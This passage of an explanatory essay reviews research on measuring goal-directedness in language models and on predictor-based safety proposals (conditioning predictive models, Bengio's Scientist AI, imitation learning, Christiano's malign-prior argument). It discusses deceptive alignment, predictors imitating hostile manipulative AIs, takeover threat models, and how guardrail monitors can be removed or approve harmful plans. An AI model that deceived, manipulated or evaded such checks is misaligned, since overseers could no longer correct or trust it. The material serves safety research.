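MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff, while a simulated wind sometimes pushed it off course. As they replaced more of the agent's best moves with random ones, the score fell towards zero. When they made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four, the score for the four-square goal also fell, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. But the agent always headed for the nearest part of the goal, so a narrower goal explained its behaviour better, and the score stayed high when the researchers searched for the best-fitting goal.

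How goal-directed a system appears can depend on which goals we test for. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the highest possible score for goal-directedness if we allow utility functions that simply value its own actions. They therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little, and they propose choosing a goal that concerns something beyond the system's actions.

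The coin toss shows why this is difficult for language models. If we treat "heads" and "tails" as a choice between two tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rescaled probability of 99% in the water-supply example gives a score of about 0.63 out of 0.69, while a model that gave each outcome 50% would score zero. The score correctly distinguishes the two models, but the outcome is only a word in the model's own text until something carries out the chosen task. We also can't tell from the score whether the preference belongs to the model or the Assistant.

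The measure has other limits. Researchers must be able to run different strategies in the system's environment, and the calculation may be impractical for large systems. A goal that predicts behaviour well in familiar situations may not predict it in new ones. A low score does not prove that a system has no goals, because researchers may have tested for the wrong goals.

### A language model in a maze

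A system that has a goal may still fail to reach it because it lacks the ability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a measure by Everitt and colleagues (2025) that accounts for this by comparing a model's performance with what its relevant abilities should allow. For example, if a model can do each of two independent steps 90% of the time, it should complete both about 81% of the time. If it completes both only 50% of the time, it is not making full use of its abilities. Everitt and colleagues found that goal-directedness in language models differs measurably from performance and carries over between tasks.

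Arghal and colleagues tested a model's behaviour and examined its activations. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to move through grids one step at a time to reach a goal square. The model could see the whole grid as text. On the smallest grids (7×7), 97% of its moves were on a shortest path, compared with 79% on the largest (15×15). Walls made a bigger difference, as all its moves were optimal on open grids but only 67% were in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, had no significant effect, so the model was not relying on a habit such as moving right.

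The model also handled instrumental steps. When a locked door blocked the way, it collected the key and reached the goal in every run. But it was biased towards keys even when they had no use. With the door removed, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and only one had a key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time.

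Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes overrode the goal in the prompt. If so, the model behaved a little like the Manhattan taxi model, which produced routes typical of its training data even when a more direct route was available. An agent that cared only about reaching the goal square would ignore a useless key that lay off the shortest path.

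The researchers then used probes to reconstruct the model's internal map. The best probes identified about 70% of squares correctly and placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but they were poor at locating walls. About 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one, so the model may have been pursuing the goal with an inaccurate map. Some of these matches are probably coincidences, since there are only four directions and often more than one leads towards the goal. Overall, the real grid explained the model's moves slightly better than the single most likely reconstruction did.

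The activations also contained information about later moves. A probe could predict the model's next move 42% of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66% of the time afterward, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the reasoning, a probe predicted the next five moves correctly 7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. Longer plans became harder to predict after the reasoning, perhaps because the model had shifted its attention to the immediate decision.

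These probes do not show that the model uses the maps and plans decoded from it. When Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with those from a grid where the agent or goal was elsewhere, the model's choices changed only if they edited all the layers at once, and only at certain tokens. Editing a single layer at the positions where they had read the map had no effect. The evidence for an internal goal is therefore weaker than in the taxi model, where editing one representation redirected the car. Running the same tests on a base model and on versions from successive stages of post-training would show whether reinforcement learning strengthens the model's pursuit of the goal or only improves its map and its ability to plan.

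## Can a very capable predictor be used without creating an agent?

If current systems get their agency mainly from post-training and from the programs that run them in a loop, developers could leave out both and use a powerful predictor directly. The predictor would still have to do valuable work, and people would have to be able to read its output and act on it safely.

### Predicting research that nobody has done

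*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) suggests asking a predictor what text would appear under chosen conditions. For example, a user with a scientific problem would describe circumstances in which someone had probably solved it, and the model would predict what that person wrote.

Small changes in the conditions can matter a great deal. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it continued that there was no single solution, which is a fair prediction of what most people would write under that title. When they labelled the document as a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research group, the model wrote an introduction that promised a full solution. (This version of GPT-3.5 had been through post-training, so the test is only a rough guide to a pure predictor.)

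A more ambitious user could ask the model for research from the future. If developers labelled all training text with its date and web address, the user could request an article that a respected forum will publish in 2050. The model would have to predict what researchers will discover by then. In informal tests, however, GPT-3.5 seemed to write like a present-day author imagining the future.

The user can only specify what a document looks like, not what is true. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to predicting the images from a security camera. The prediction is the same whether a diamond is still in its vault or a thief has taken it and put up a screen that shows the diamond in place. Likewise, a user who asks for a paper that solves a problem is asking for one that appears to solve it.

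### When the likely author is an AI

The main difficulty is that the best explanation for a brilliant paper may be that an AI wrote it. Suppose AI systems write 10% of future papers, and a breakthrough appears in one in 10,000 of those but only one in 1,000,000 human papers. Out of ten million papers, the one million written by AI systems would contain 100 breakthroughs, and the nine million written by people would contain 9. A breakthrough paper is therefore about 92% likely to come from an AI (100/109), so a good predictor of such papers will mostly imitate AI systems, whatever those systems' aims.

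More impressive requests make the problem worse. If papers by people and by AI systems were equally likely to be competent, asking for a competent paper would leave the AI share at 10%. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong chess game, whose players would probably have been human in 1990 but almost certainly computers by 2022. AI systems have since solved open problems in mathematics, so recent training text gives a predictor more evidence that a striking new proof came from an AI.

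If the imitated AI were trying to manipulate its readers, the predictor would write its best guess at the manipulation. This can be dangerous even if the predictor isn't superintelligent, just as it would be unwise to trust a person doing their best to act like a hostile superintelligence. If the predictor expects 20% of the AI systems capable of a breakthrough to be hostile, about 18% of its breakthrough papers would imitate a hostile author. The method is therefore safest if advanced AI was going to be safe anyway, and gives little protection otherwise.

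One remedy is to add a condition that makes AI authors less likely, such as a solar flare or a war that destroys computer chip factories. If this reduced the AI share of papers from 10% to 0.1%, only about 9% of breakthroughs would come from AI.

But such conditions become unsafe when they are too unlikely, because the model may assign some probability to the possibility that a hostile superintelligence already exists and can fake any evidence. Suppose that probability is 1 in 100,000. If the user's conditions have a 1 in 1,000 chance of arising in the ordinary way, the chance that the superintelligence faked them is about 1%. If they have only a 1 in 10 million chance of arising that way, the chance that they were faked rises to about 99%. For the same reason, a user can't safely feed a predicted year of research back into the model and ask for the next year, since a year's research appearing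 overnight is itself very unlikely. Hubinger and colleagues consider running many short projects side by side instead, but if each had an independent 1% chance of imitating a hostile AI, 100 projects would have a 63% chance of including at least one that did.

Developers could also remove AI-written text from the training data, hoping the model would learn never to predict an AI author. They would have to remove nearly all of it, but developers now add synthetic text on purpose. Even if they removed it, a hostile AI could persuade people to write what it wanted.

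Hubinger and colleagues conclude that conditioning can safely provide only what a group of very capable people could achieve in perfect conditions over perhaps five years. They hope this would be enough to work out how to control more powerful systems. Written reasoning has the same limit, because the user has to trust the reasoner the model imitates.

### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to avoid imitation altogether. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" with two parts, neither of which has goals of its own. One is a world model that generates theories to explain the data, and the other answers questions using those theories.

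Suppose two theories of a disease fit the evidence, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The first gives a drug a 90% chance of working, and the second gives it 10%. The system would give the drug a 66% chance of working (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1), rather than treat the more likely theory as certain and answer 90%.

Bengio and colleagues argue that such probabilities are also enough to design good experiments. If a positive blood test has a probability of 90% under the first theory and 10% under the second, the test will help to decide between them, but it would be useless if the probability were 50% under both. This partly answers Byrnes, who thinks open-ended discovery requires a system to choose ideas for their consequences. A program that picks the most informative experiment does choose actions for their expected results, but its objective is in code that people can read.

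*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a system could learn from human text without imitating it. Before training, a program would rewrite most text as records of who claimed what. "The drug works" would become "the company claimed that the drug works", which can be true even if the drug is useless. A part of the system called the Explainer would then suggest possible reasons for the claim, which must include that the drug works.

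Suppose 10% of new drugs work, and companies claim success for 90% of those that work and 60% of those that don't. A model that continues company announcements should predict a claim of success 63% of the time. But by Bayes' rule, a drug for which a company has claimed success has only a 14% chance of working (0.09 / 0.63). If users could reliably ask a model what is true, rather than what text is likely to come next, they could ask whether a hypothesis was true and would not need to request a breakthrough paper and worry about who wrote it.

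This depends on the model learning the intended meaning of "X is true". In most subjects the training data contain many claims and few direct observations, so the model might learn that "X is true" means most experts would say X. Bengio and colleagues expect the model to learn the intended meaning because one fact can explain many people's claims, but they say this assumption needs testing. They also acknowledge that a model could have beliefs it cannot express in words.

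### What LawZero has proved

The training has to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that nobody rewards or selects a model for what happens after it gives an answer. This rules out choosing between saved versions of the model by their success after release, since that could favour self-fulfilling forecasts. The model can still predict how people would respond to its answers.

The main theorem in the 2026 paper limits the probability that training produces a dangerous model. It defines a dangerous model as one that would cause a specified harm with more than a set probability, even behind a safety filter. We group all the models that random initialisation could produce by their training loss. R is the highest share of dangerous models in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training could raise that share. Then

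P(dangerous model) ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Suppose a model had to underestimate a danger on 40 occasions to cause such harm, and a random model had a 50% chance of doing so each time. If the errors were independent, about one model in a trillion would make all 40. Even if training multiplied this share by 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous model would be about one in a billion.

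However, a network makes all its predictions with the same weights, so its errors need not be independent. A single mistake in what it learned about which chemicals are toxic could cause all 40 errors. The theorem shows how R and C combine, but the claim that both are small rests on separate arguments.

Bengio's non-profit organisation, LawZero, is trying to turn the design into a working system. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that LawZero started with $30 million and just over a dozen researchers, and planned to demonstrate the method on open-source models before seeking the resources for a larger one. The 2026 paper gives requirements for the program that separates claims from facts, but not a finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions,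 and proposes experiments to test them. In late 2026, CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* still described a trustworthy AI as something LawZero "strives to develop".

### Turning answers into actions

Even a perfect Scientist AI could become part of an agent. Suppose a program queries this predictor for the probability that a company will make a profit after each of three actions. The predictor returns 40% for cutting prices, 55% for launching a new product and 70% for spreading false rumours about a competitor. The program selects the action with the highest probability, spreads the rumours, enters the result and queries the predictor again. The predictor has no preference about profits, but together with the program it behaves like an agent that prefers to make them.

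Bengio and colleagues accept that someone could use their predictor this way. Their own design puts any agency in separate code that people can inspect. It also adds a guardrail, which uses the predictor to estimate the harm an action or answer would cause. For instance, the estimated chance of serious harm might be 1 in 10,000 if the system withholds an answer and 1 in 1,000 if it answers. If the operators allow at most a fivefold increase, the system will withhold the answer, because giving it would raise the risk tenfold.

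A user who controls the software could remove the guardrail. Even if it stays in place, a program that searches for effective plans may find harmful ones that the guardrail wrongly approves. If the guardrail wrongly approved one harmful plan in 10,000, a program that proposed 100,000 harmful plans would get about ten approved. These errors could be scattered and unintentional, so the theorem would not rule them out. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse, adversarial questions and the safety of agents built on the predictor from their result.

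The objection therefore refutes any claim that a safe predictor prevents dangerous agents, but it is weaker against the claim that the predictor is a safer component. In the example, a person chose profit as the objective, and anyone who reads the code can find it. If reinforcement learning had put a similar objective into a model's weights, researchers might not be able to find it.

### Would an imitation of people be safe?

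In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced system that simply imitates people would probably not take over the world and let everyone die. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with such control would accept human extinction. A system that took over and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, which an advanced imitator should not be.

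Cohen and Hutter then reply to six arguments for the opposite conclusion. In one, Yudkowsky reasons that a predictor must choose what to pay attention to, that such choices need a goal, and that most goals are easier to achieve after taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter answer that the part of the network making these choices would only ever have affected the computation around it. A model of its actions' effects that covers only that computation would be simpler than one that includes the outside world, and would explain its experience just as well.

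Several arguments start from the human behaviour that the system imitates. Yudkowsky also argues that a system which can simulate people making plans must itself be able to plan, and could use that ability to take over. Cohen and Hutter reply that making a plan is different from carrying it out, and that people's plans are rarely ruthlessly optimal. David Krueger, an AI researcher, suggests that a system might mistakenly learn "achieve X in the best way" instead of "achieve X as a person would", because the first rule is simpler. Cohen and Hutter answer that the simpler rule fits the data badly, since people visibly don't take over the world to make sure they finish a task. Gwern imagines a model that infers it is a character in a story about a superintelligence. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author could not write a working plan for taking over the world, so an imitation of the author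 would not write one either.

Cohen and Hutter also consider deceptive alignment, in which a part of the network with its own goal imitates people during training so that it can act differently later. During training, this part would only approve the imitation, which a fixed "yes" could do just as well, so gradient descent should weaken it or put its weights to better use. They admit that this reply is not decisive, because it depends on the design of the network. Hubinger and colleagues, one of whom helped develop the original argument about deception, also think deceptive alignment is less likely in predictors, because once a model understands the world, the goal of predicting the next token takes little extra information to specify, and a deceptive goal would not be much simpler.

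These replies do not address every weakness in the basic argument. Developers could run many copies of an imitation of a person. If a million copies each worked ten times as fast as a human, they would do ten million years of human work in one year. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that a system with ordinary human flaws could be dangerous for this reason. Each copy might behave like a person, but nobody knows what a person with that much power would do.

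The argument also requires the model to imitate people well in situations missing from its training data, because nobody has ever been in a position to take over the world. A low average loss is weak evidence that it will do so in such rare cases. Cohen and Hutter discuss systems that learn from human behaviour, but recent models also learn from AI-written text, so they may be imitating another AI instead of a person.

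### Agents inside the hypotheses

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the remaining argument in 2016. It applies most clearly to an ideal predictor that considers every possible program, as in Solomonoff induction. Some of those programs describe whole universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in a few of them. The beings might realise that predictors elsewhere are simulating them. They could then broadcast a copy of the data that such a predictor is trying to predict, and switch to different data at a crucial moment. If the predictor gave enough weight to the program describing their universe, the beings would control the predictor's output. They could, for example, make it recommend building an AI that serves them.

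More training data would not expose the beings, because their broadcast matches the data perfectly until they choose to deviate. The weight of their hypothesis therefore depends on how long its description is. Suppose an ordinary explanation takes 100 bits to specify where in the world the data come from. The beings would only target places where influence is valuable, and picking one of those might take 40 bits. If describing the beings and their scheme took another 50 bits, and the rest of both descriptions were equally long, their hypothesis would be 10 bits shorter than the ordinary one and have about 1,000 times the weight.

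Cohen and Hutter reply that a third hypothesis is better than either. In this hypothesis, the data come from a randomly chosen place where influence is valuable, and the beings are left out. This saves the same 60 bits. If defining such places directly took 20 bits, the new hypothesis would be 30 bits shorter than the one with the beings and have about a billion times as much weight. It also contains nobody who could send a false message.

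This works only if the direct definition is shorter, and leaving out a step does not always shorten a description. A short program can calculate the first million digits of pi, but listing the digits without the calculation takes far more space. In the same way, the shortest definition of "places where influence is valuable" might be a program that simulates intelligent beings and lets them work it out. Cohen and Hutter give reasons to doubt this. The scheme would use a lot of resources, and the beings could never verify that it had worked. Intelligent beings would not necessarily try it, and describing beings who would takes extra bits. Cohen and Hutter also point out that if the hypothesis were simpler, we should believe it about our own observations. That conclusion is strange, but this does not prove that the program is long. Their reply makes Christiano's argument much less convincing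 but does not refute it.

The argument may matter less for real systems. A transformer does not evaluate every program, and according to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano thinks his argument is only possibly correct for the systems developers will build. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a similar problem could arise if a network learned a very general method of searching for explanations of its data. It might then assign significant probability to the hypothesis that a future AI was simulating its data. Choosing better conditions would not help, since anything a user specified could also happen in a simulation. They would prefer a model with a fixed representation of how people collect its training text, but think developers would have to examine the network's internals to be confident they had one.

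Scientist AI does not automatically avoid the problem either. Its theorem measures honesty against the correct Bayesian probabilities. If those probabilities gave a lot of weight to the beings, an honest predictor would pass on their message. Bengio and colleagues assume that the correct probabilities would be good enough for recognising the relevant dangers.

### What each proposal assumes

| | Training | Use | Competition |
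|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | Pretraining produces a true predictor, and fine-tuning does not turn it into something else | Users ask only for work that people could have done | Language models are the first very powerful systems, and human-level research is enough to prepare for stronger ones |
| Bengio and colleagues | Developers can separate claims from facts, and never select a model for the effects of its answers | Operators keep the guardrail and inspect the code around the predictor | Someone pays for a predictor at least as capable as the agents it monitors |
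| Cohen and Hutter | The training data come from people, and the imitation remains accurate in unfamiliar situations | Nobody trains the imitator further to pursue long-term results | Governments restrict agents that plan over long periods |

The assumptions about training already conflict with common practice. The coin-toss experiment suggests that post-training made Claude Sonnet 4.5 a worse predictor. Hubinger and colleagues accept that their approach could become uncompetitive if fine-tuning has this sort of effect, because developers would have to change fine-tuning substantially or stop using it.

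Companies also have commercial reasons to build agents. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that Bengio acknowledges most leading companies are still pursuing them. He hopes that a Scientist AI could make agents safer by checking their actions, so LawZero would not have to persuade everyone to stop building them. But a Scientist AI less capable than the agent it checks may miss a harmful plan, and LawZero would need far more than its initial funding to match the leading companies.

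Cohen and Hutter want regulators to restrict agents that plan over long periods and to be more lenient with imitation learners. This distinction would be hard to apply to the leading systems of 2026, which are trained both by imitation and by reward. A regulator would have to decide how much reward-based training, and over how long a task, turns an imitation learner into a long-term planner.
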